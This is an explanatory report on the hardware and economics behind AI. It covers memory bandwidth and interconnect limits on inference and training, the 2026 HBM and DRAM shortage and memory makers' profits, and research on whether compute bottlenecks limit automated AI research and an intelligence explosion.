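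### The bandwidth rule

A chip can't work faster than its circuits allow, and it can't work faster than its data arrives. This gives a simple rule:

Speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" means the number of arithmetic operations a chip does with each byte it reads from memory. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, an H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but its memory delivers only 3.35 terabytes a second. To use its full arithmetic capacity, the chip has to do about 600 operations with every byte. Writing text for one user takes only two, a multiplication and an addition for each one-byte weight, so the chip would use about 0.3% of that capacity.

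Suppose a model needs 100 gigabytes of weights for each token, and the memory delivers 8 terabytes a second. Reading the weights once takes:

100 gigabytes ÷ 8,000 gigabytes per second = 0.0125 seconds

The chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token, so one user can get at most 80 tokens a second. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not raise this limit.

Serving many users together raises the total number of tokens a second, because the chip can use each weight it fetches for everyone's next token. At one byte per weight, a token takes 200 billion operations. If the chip can do 4 × 10^15 operations a second, it can compute at most 20,000 tokens a second. A single user gets 80 tokens a second, which leaves 99.6% of that capacity unused. The chip reaches its limit at 250 users, when each still gets 80 tokens a second, and with 500 users each gets 40.

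Memory often runs out before the chip can serve that many people. The chip stores intermediate results for each conversation, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't reprocess the whole text for every new token. If a long conversation takes 5 gigabytes and the chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, only 20 conversations fit beside the model's weights. Generating one token for each user requires reading all of that memory, which takes 25 milliseconds, so each user gets 40 tokens a second. The total is 800 tokens a second, or 4% of what the chip's arithmetic speed would allow.

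This is a particular problem for agents, which may work through large amounts of code or text in one session. SemiAnalysis reports that long sessions strain HBM so much that operators have to move part of the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and bring it back quickly when the agent continues. Agents also reuse the same opening text many times, so it helps to send each request to a machine that already holds the results of processing that text. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), agents' needs for arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity vary so much between uses that data centers will need a wider mix of hardware.

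Software can partly make up for limited bandwidth. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data to be moved and doubles the limit in the example to 160 tokens a second, though too much compression makes the model worse. A small model can also predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. When most predictions are right, a single user gets more than 80 tokens a second from the same memory.

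### Links between chips

Dividing the model among several accelerators, each with its own memory, also increases bandwidth. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the weights, they can read them all in 1.6 milliseconds, which would allow 640 tokens a second. But the chips also have to combine their results as they go. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the time for one such exchange among eight GPUs in a server at about 10 microseconds. A model with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer would spend 2 milliseconds on them, so each token would take about 3.6 milliseconds and the user would get 280 a second. Using 64 chips, eight times as many, would raise this to about 450 a second if each exchange took the same time.

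Epoch AI's modeling of the economics of inference also found that network latency is a critical bottleneck for fast responses. For models that use all their weights for every token, the maximum speed rises with roughly the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth increases that speed by only about 26%. Quadrupling the number of weights cuts it by about half.

Most leading models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. They divide many of their layers into "experts" and send each token to a few of them. This reduces the work per token, but different users' tokens need different experts, so the system has to keep every expert in memory and read most of them for a large batch. Nvidia's 72-chip racks suit such models because NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, links every chip to every other one. Earlier servers linked only eight chips this way.

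Patel, Quilici, Shan and four colleagues (2026) compared these systems for SemiAnalysis. According to a summary on the forum SemiWiki, a Blackwell rack produced up to about 100 times as much text as a well-tuned H100 system when users wanted fast responses, and 10 to 65 times as much per dollar. The rack's advantage shrank at the highest speeds, because the batches were small enough to fit in one eight-chip server. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links, since Blackwell chips also have faster arithmetic and memory. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) also reports a large gain over the H100's generation in the number of coding agents served per megawatt, measured by replaying recorded sessions.

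These improvements affect estimates of how much AI work the world can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, and a forecast of the number of automated researchers based on chip sales alone would have been too low. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicted that long agent sessions would run short of compute first, and that the best models would become more expensive to use.

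### Optical links across a data center

Copper cables can carry data at these speeds for only a few meters, which is enough inside a rack. Over longer distances, a device called a transceiver turns the electrical signal into laser light and sends it through glass fiber to a second transceiver, which turns it back. Each conversion uses power, so chipmakers are starting to put the optical parts right beside the switch chips that direct traffic.

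Feeding in the training text takes little bandwidth. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a framework for modeling AI hardware, estimates the rate at under a megabyte a second, though images and video need far more. The heavy traffic is between the chips. If every chip in one half of a data center has to send data to the other half at once, the links between the halves may not have enough capacity, however fast each chip's connection is.

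Distance adds a delay that no one can pay to remove. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometer of fiber, which is about half the time of an exchange among the eight GPUs in the earlier example. This delay hardly affects a model in use, but it could affect very large training runs.

### How large can a training run get?

Training processes millions of tokens at once, so a chip can do a lot of arithmetic with each weight. But a larger run must be divided among more chips to finish in the same time, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every calculation. Multiplying two square grids of numbers with *n* rows takes *n*³ multiplications but requires moving only about 3*n*² numbers, so smaller pieces involve fewer operations per byte. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 needs pieces with about 900 rows and columns to stay busy.

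A 2024 study simulated training runs of increasing size, trying every way of dividing the work among the chips and choosing the fastest. For a three-month run on H100s, efficiency began to fall significantly beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, where each chip did less than 80% of the useful work it could have done alone. A developer could still do a larger run by buying more chips, but would get less work from each.

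They also found a limit near 2 × 10^31 FLOP that no number of chips could overcome. Training proceeds in steps, and each step has to finish before the next can start. Within a step, data has to pass through the model's layers in order. The limit follows from a few assumptions:

1. The model has 100 layers, each step needs four matrix multiplications per layer one after another, and each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
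2. Three months allow about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
3. A common rule calls for 20 training tokens per weight, so the largest model has about 4.4 × 10^14 weights.
4. Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, which gives 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP.

Halving the delay would allow twice as many steps, and so twice as many tokens and a model twice as large, which would raise the limit fourfold. Doubling the number of tokens per step (the batch size) has the same effect, as long as the model still learns as much from each token. Beyond a certain batch size it learns less, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that size one of the most important unknowns.

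The table shows where efficiency would start to fall under other assumptions, for models that use all their weights for every token.

| Assumption | Efficiency falls beyond |
|---|---|
| H100s with 2024 networks | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 2024 hardware, batch size growing much faster with scale | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

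The estimates are very sensitive to the assumptions and are mostly too optimistic. For example, the simulated chips never fail. Cost is likely to stop developers long before they reach the latency wall. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars, and the wall is at 20 times as much compute. The lower threshold is about 200 times the size of a recent leading training run, and developers would reach it in under four years at the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed.

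Newer hardware has probably raised that threshold, since racks that connect 72 chips are a step toward NVLink speed between all chips. But faster chips need more data. In the simulations, the H100 reached its threshold slightly earlier than the older A100 because its arithmetic had improved more than its network. A tenfold cut in delays would also be hard to achieve in a large building, because it would leave 0.9 microseconds per multiplication, and light travels only about 180 meters through fiber in that time.

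Larger batches may have made a bigger difference. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with batches of up to about 63 million tokens, almost 16 times the 4 million in the calculation above. That would raise the latency wall about 250-fold if everything else stayed the same. The comparison is rough, because V3 sends each token to only a few experts, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph don't know how far that allows batches to grow.

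### Training at several sites

Developers have also begun to train a single model at more than one site. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and Microsoft has connected sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fiber. In the simplest method, each site trains a full copy of the model on different text, so the sites need to combine their results only once per step.

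If the model has a trillion weights and the sites exchange two bytes for each, every step requires a 2-terabyte transfer. Over fiber that carries 10 terabits a second, this takes 1.6 seconds, and a distance of 1,000 kilometers adds only 5 milliseconds. With 10-second steps, the sites can send most of the data while they calculate. Methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo let each site take hundreds of steps between exchanges, which greatly reduces the traffic but may make the training less effective.

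Training at several sites helps most with electricity, because a developer can combine several modest grid connections instead of waiting for one very large one. It doesn't help with the latency wall, because a training step near the wall would last 3.6 milliseconds, too short for a signal to reach a site 400 kilometers away and return.

### Why HBM takes so many wafers

HBM uses DRAM, the same basic kind of memory as phones and laptops, but with far more connections. Naji notes in *Total Recall* that HBM's data path is 16 times as wide as an ordinary memory channel, and that the newest generation, HBM4, doubles the width to 2,048 bits. At 11 gigabits a second per connection, a stack delivers about 2.8 terabytes a second, the speed given in TechRadar's *Micron takes the HBM lead with fastest ever HBM4 memory*.

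Manufacturers make room for the connections by etching thousands of tiny holes through each memory chip and filling them with metal. They then grind the chips thin and stack them, often 12 high, on a base chip that handles communication. The holes and extra circuits take up space that could have stored data. Stacking also multiplies the risk of defects. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of being sound, only about 78% of the stacks will work, and the good chips in the rest will go to waste.

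High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and S&P Global (2026) reports that the ratio is rising with each generation. TrendForce (2026) cites industry estimates that Samsung and SK Hynix can each process 150,000 to 200,000 HBM wafers a month, three to four times as many as Micron. Wafers used for HBM can't be used to make memory for phones, laptops or ordinary servers.

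A manufacturer therefore has to charge about three times as much per bit for HBM to earn the same revenue from a wafer. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, the standard memory for servers and PCs, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). By October 2026, ordinary memory had become so expensive that it earned more per wafer than HBM. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) quotes an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint who put ordinary memory at about $2 per gigabit and HBM4 at close to $4. At those prices, the wafer area that yields $4 of HBM4 could have yielded at least $6 of ordinary memory.

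Manufacturers have reasons to keep making HBM anyway, since they agree on prices and quantities with buyers well in advance and don't want to lose Nvidia as a customer when the shortage ends. But the comparison suggests that HBM prices still have room to rise, and that AI companies compete with phone buyers for memory.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Forecasters underestimated the shortage at first. In October 2025, TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 18–23% that quarter. They rose 45–50%, and Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports that TrendForce then forecast a further 90–95% rise for the first quarter of 2026. Cloud companies had started buying more ordinary servers as well as AI servers, because AI was moving from training to everyday use. Suppliers had only two to three weeks of stock, according to The Korea Herald's *Memory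 supercycle builds as HBM demand lifts Samsung, SK hynix earnings* (2025).

The contract price of a common 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Counterpoint found that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4%. Almost all of the increase came from higher prices. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, which freed some memory for data centers.

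Price increases have slowed since then. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Nearly half of all purchases now fall under long-term contracts that cap prices, and phone and PC makers can hardly afford to pay more.

### What the memory makers earned

The figures below are for the quarter ending in September 2026, or on September 3 for Micron.

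| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, chip division | $110 billion | $80 billion | 72% | – |
| SK Hynix | $78 billion | $62 billion | 80% | 47% |
| Micron | $54 billion | $44 billion | 81% | 32% |

Samsung's figures come from The Tribune's *Samsung Electronics posts record USD 80.19 billion operating profit* (2026), and Micron's from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). The three memory companies together made about $186 billion, while Nvidia's operating profit was about $77 billion. The memory companies' totals include flash storage and, at Samsung, chips made for other companies, so not all of this came from AI or from DRAM.

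Most of the recent increase in SK Hynix's revenue looks like scarcity rent. SK Hynix (2025) reported revenue of 24.4 trillion won for the third quarter of 2025, and SK Hynix (2026) reported 104.6 trillion a year later. Operating profit rose by 72 trillion won over the same period, so about 90% of the extra revenue became profit. Better products explain some of that, but costs would have risen much more if the company had mainly sold more memory.

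Memory makers have captured far more of the value of their scarce product than ASML has, although ASML is harder to replace. Memory makers sell much of their output at prices that change every quarter, and until recently few of their customers had long-term contracts. ASML sets the prices of its tools years before customers pay for them, and has chosen to raise those prices slowly.

With so few large sellers, some of the profit could also come from market power. The sellers don't appear to be holding back memory they could make today, since they have customers for all of it. It would be harder to detect whether they were expanding slowly to keep prices high. Samsung plans to invest 84.4 trillion won in 2026 and return 90 to 110 trillion to shareholders. But more investment might not increase supply quickly. Most of Micron's planned increase in spending is for construction that will provide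 new factory space in late 2028 and beyond, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026).

Smaller manufacturers have benefited too. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron's combined share of DRAM revenue fell from 91.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 87% a year later. Taiwan's Nanya, which makes older types of memory that the large companies are abandoning, increased its revenue by 60% in one quarter.

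Customers are now trying to secure supplies years ahead. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Counting orders still under discussion, it considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Samsung wants commitments for 60–70% of its capacity through 2030. These contracts protect the sellers if demand falls, as it has after earlier memory booms. In return, they cap prices, which leaves part of the rent with the customers who signed.

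Memory makers disagree on how long the shortage will last. SK Hynix expects it to continue through 2030, and Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports that customers want twice as much HBM as the company can deliver. Samsung says only that the shortage could extend into 2028. Both companies have an interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts now.

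The shortage also hurts part of Samsung's own business. Its division for phones, televisions and appliances lost 0.8 trillion won in the same quarter that its chip division made 106.5 trillion.

### Lasers and optical parts

The lasers in optical links are also scarce, but the industry that makes them is much smaller. Many are made from indium phosphide, a brittle material that comes in smaller wafers than silicon, so manufacturers can't simply use spare capacity in ordinary chip factories. The American companies Lumentum and Coherent are leading suppliers. Chinese companies such as InnoLight and Eoptolink assemble many of the transceivers that contain the lasers.

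A buyer in a hurry would pay far more than the usual price for a laser, because a missing one can delay a system that costs thousands of times as much. But laser makers' bargaining power is limited because they sell mostly to a few very large customers, who can sign long contracts, pay for new factories or help a competitor get started. Engineers can also redesign a system to use fewer lasers, or keep more of the traffic on copper by fitting more chips into each rack. At the start of 2026, Lumentum's quarterly sales were below $1 billion, less than Micron now takes in every two days.

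## Experiments as a limit on AI research

An AI system can propose a change to a training method in seconds, but someone usually has to train a model with the change to find out whether it works. Training takes accelerators and time, even if the researchers cost little. If AI systems take over the thinking and coding, ideas will become plentiful, and the compute to test them could become the bottleneck on AI research.

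### The research cycle

A researcher thinks of an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, studies the result and starts again. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is a small example of this cycle. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's rough estimate that each 1% of speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

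METR also let six AI models work on the contest alone, with up to $10,000 per attempt for compute and running costs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but closer checks showed their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. These results may understate what AI can do, because the starting code was already highly optimized and stronger models have come out since. But METR (2026) thinks AI systems can plausibly do well on toy problems without being able to improve a leading developer's algorithms.

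Training a model in the speedrun takes two minutes, but experiments at a leading developer can take days or weeks, and a final training run takes months. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by about 40% a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. If AI progress became several times faster, even a model trained for three months would be out of date by the time it was finished.

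Developers can run many experiments at once, but this takes more accelerators and doesn't help when the design of one experiment depends on the result of another. AI systems that do research also run on accelerators, so if the number of accelerators is fixed, each additional system leaves a little less compute for testing ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

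### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it has become. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, six for thinking, coding and analysis and four for the experiment. If AI does the first part 20 times faster, it takes 0.3 days instead of six, but the experiment still takes four:

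1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/20) = 1 ÷ 0.43 = 2.3

The cycle is only 2.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking and coding would raise this to just 2.5, so any large further gain has to come from shortening the experiment. If researchers could get the same answer in two days instead of four, the cycle would take 2.3 days and be 4.3 times as fast as originally.

The law assumes that people go on working in the same way. But a company with cheap coders could have them check every experiment for mistakes before it starts, or stop unpromising runs early. Fewer runs would then be wasted, and the speed-up would be larger than 2.3. It would be smaller if the AI systems produced so many ideas that experiments had to queue for accelerators.

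Anthropic's contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, but a post in METR's *Notes* concludes from this only that individual researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that in informal polls, employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet METR found that the company's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before. Amdahl's law gives this result if AI made about half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged.

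The match may be a coincidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Part of the progress also comes from growing compute, which doesn't depend on how fast anyone writes code.

### How much developers spend on experiments

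Denain and Wu estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. The share was 88% at Z.ai and 77% at MiniMax, although their budgets were $216 million and $141 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion.

A company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from them which ideas work. MiniMax seems to fit this expectation, but Z.ai spent nearly as large a share on other work as OpenAI did. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one family of video models, Hailuo. Excluding the final runs of those models would raise MiniMax's share for other work to as much as 88%, the same as Z.ai's.

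These budgets show that developers think experiments are worth a lot of money, but not what would happen if a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers and no more accelerators. That depends on how easily research labor can replace compute.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, was the first attempt to measure how well careful thought can make up for a lack of compute. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from four developers: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

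Whitfill and Wu use prices to estimate how easily companies can substitute compute for labor. Compute became much cheaper over this period while wages rose. If the two are easy to substitute, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would increase the ratio of compute to staff by about 20%. In their baseline model, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

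The second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If a company's research compute and the compute needed to train its models both grow tenfold, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that companies couldn't do without experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

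Whether a software-driven explosion is plausible depends on the choice of model. If the inputs are substitutes, an explosion can happen as long as improvements don't become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, it can happen only if each improvement makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible.

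The data can't show which model is right, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research each year. Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company and year. In the second model, the number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption fixes it at one third in every observation. Because the number never varies, the data can't show how companies respond to changes in it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

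The ratio of one to three also looks very different from the nine to one that Denain and Wu's figures imply for OpenAI, though the press report probably counted many preliminary runs as training. An error in the ratio wouldn't distort either estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it could distort both if the true ratio changed as companies grew.

The baseline model has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, and doing so reverses it. The high elasticity also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1. Nearly all the observations also come from a time when people did the research, and AI researchers might use compute quite differently.

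### The case that fixed compute need not stop an explosion

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) begins with the skeptics' best calculation. With the production function from the section on income, equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up software progress by at most:

Maximum speed-up = 2^[σ/(1 − σ)]

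where σ is the elasticity of substitution, if it is below 1.

| Elasticity between labor and compute | Maximum speed-up with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries are mostly between about 0.45 and 0.87. Skeptics at Epoch AI used a figure of about 0.7 from American manufacturing. At that value, an explosion would end almost as soon as it began.

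Forethought doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They come from factories where the ratio of labor to capital changed about twofold, while an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Eight AI researchers in a survey typically guessed that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one.

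Forethought's most direct argument is that the number of experiments can grow even when compute is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same accelerators can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has therefore fallen over the past ten years, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

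Companies can also change how they do research. Economists usually find that inputs are easier to replace once firms have had time to reorganize, which fast AI systems might do in weeks. They could rely on small experiments, design better ones or improve the tools around a finished model, and only one of these approaches has to work. Forethought finds it hard to believe that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. It therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, a range in which a shortage of compute would make little difference until research labor had grown about 100,000-fold.

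Despite all these arguments, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that software improvements made in under a year, without new hardware, would advance AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. It thinks limited compute might not stop an explosion, and probably wouldn't stop the early part of one.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates AI progress after full automation, with experimental compute fixed and the elasticity set to exactly 1. A company replaces every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labor. The median assumption is that this makes software progress eight times as fast, so even a fairly optimistic model assumes that most of the additional labor adds little. The simulations give a probability of about 60% that more than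 three years of AI progress fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years do.

### Objections to the optimistic case

Small experiments can replace large ones only if ideas work the same way at both sizes. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, which found that the efficiency of early training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the most valuable ideas may therefore show their benefit only in runs too large for a company with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would use it well, and they might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

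Forethought's evidence from the past ten years has a similar weakness. Near-frontier experiments became rarer, but total research compute and the number of researchers both grew enormously. Steady progress under those conditions is little guide to what would happen if compute stayed the same.

Optimists also rely on what AI researchers say about their own work. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how an intelligence explosion might go, researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Their employers' budgets suggest a larger loss. If a company spends its money well, the last dollar spent on each input achieves the same amount, so an input's share of the budget shows how much it contributes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing a model went to researchers' salaries. If compute accounts for the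 other two thirds and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a tenfold cut in compute would reduce total research input by 78%. The researchers' guess may be lower partly because some of the lost work would have been duplicated, so losing it wouldn't slow progress.

Even with enough compute for experiments, an intelligence explosion might fail for lack of compute to run the AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that an explosion requires AI systems to quickly take over a growing share of research tasks, because the remaining human tasks would otherwise hold up the research. AI systems also have to quickly do more research per accelerator, because a fixed number of accelerators would otherwise be spread ever more thinly over the automated tasks.

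Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must be above 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast AI systems are becoming more efficient. An explosion never happens when efficiency progress is in its slowest fifth, but happens 85% of the time when it is in its fastest fifth. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out any shortage of experimental compute, so 49% is the chance that the other conditions hold. The chance of an explosion on fixed hardware would be lower if experiments are a bottleneck.

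Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill argue that further analysis of the existing data won't resolve the dispute, and that the best way forward is to run experiments on AI research itself. A developer could give its teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also check whether algorithms that work in small runs keep their advantage in large ones, though only a company with a very large fleet of chips could run that test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making such trials cheaper by using AI systems instead of people. A company could also ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would cost even less.

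### How strong the feedback loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues take a more direct approach, which doesn't require knowing exactly how labor and compute combine. They ask under what condition AI progress would keep accelerating if nobody added any staff or compute. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems make research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if:

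Return to research × research gain per capability point × capability points from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first term at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research staff and experimental compute have also roughly tripled. The last term uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score. A 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency has raised a model's score by about 6.5 points, so the gain in research productivity per point has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching models raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

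The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

If algorithms become three times as efficient, the score rises by about 7 points. If each point made research 15% more productive, research would become nearly three times as productive, just enough for the next tripling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. If each point added 9%, research would become less than twice as productive, and each tripling would take longer than the one before unless the company added staff or compute.

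The true figure is probably below 9%. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research inputs, this would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But if inputs have recently grown faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in internal coding suggests, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

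The need for experiments can reduce how much each point of model improvement adds to research. When AI labor is still scarce, a better model adds a lot. Once AI labor is abundant and there are more ideas than chips to test them, the next point adds much less, and an acceleration that had been sustaining itself could stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It could also happen if AI improves only some parts of training. For example, if code uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect code would run only twice as fast.

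A growing company can escape some of these limits by using its revenue to buy more compute. This loop is slower because the company has to wait for hardware, but it is already operating at the leading developers.

### Is AI research already accelerating?

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. METR estimated statistically that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast as before, and its overall judgment was a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate includes unreleased models and relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement in real work. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

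METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and wasn't confident. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks before publication. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

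Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's latest model had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organizational investment. At the end of November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

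OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from OpenAI, reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

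That comparison makes the change look larger than it probably was. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved a lot in those years, but mostly through later stages of training that the measure doesn't cover. A return to pretraining would therefore look like a sharp acceleration even if research as a whole had sped up much less. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the faster decline mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord also suggests that the shape of the curve could result from a measurement error.

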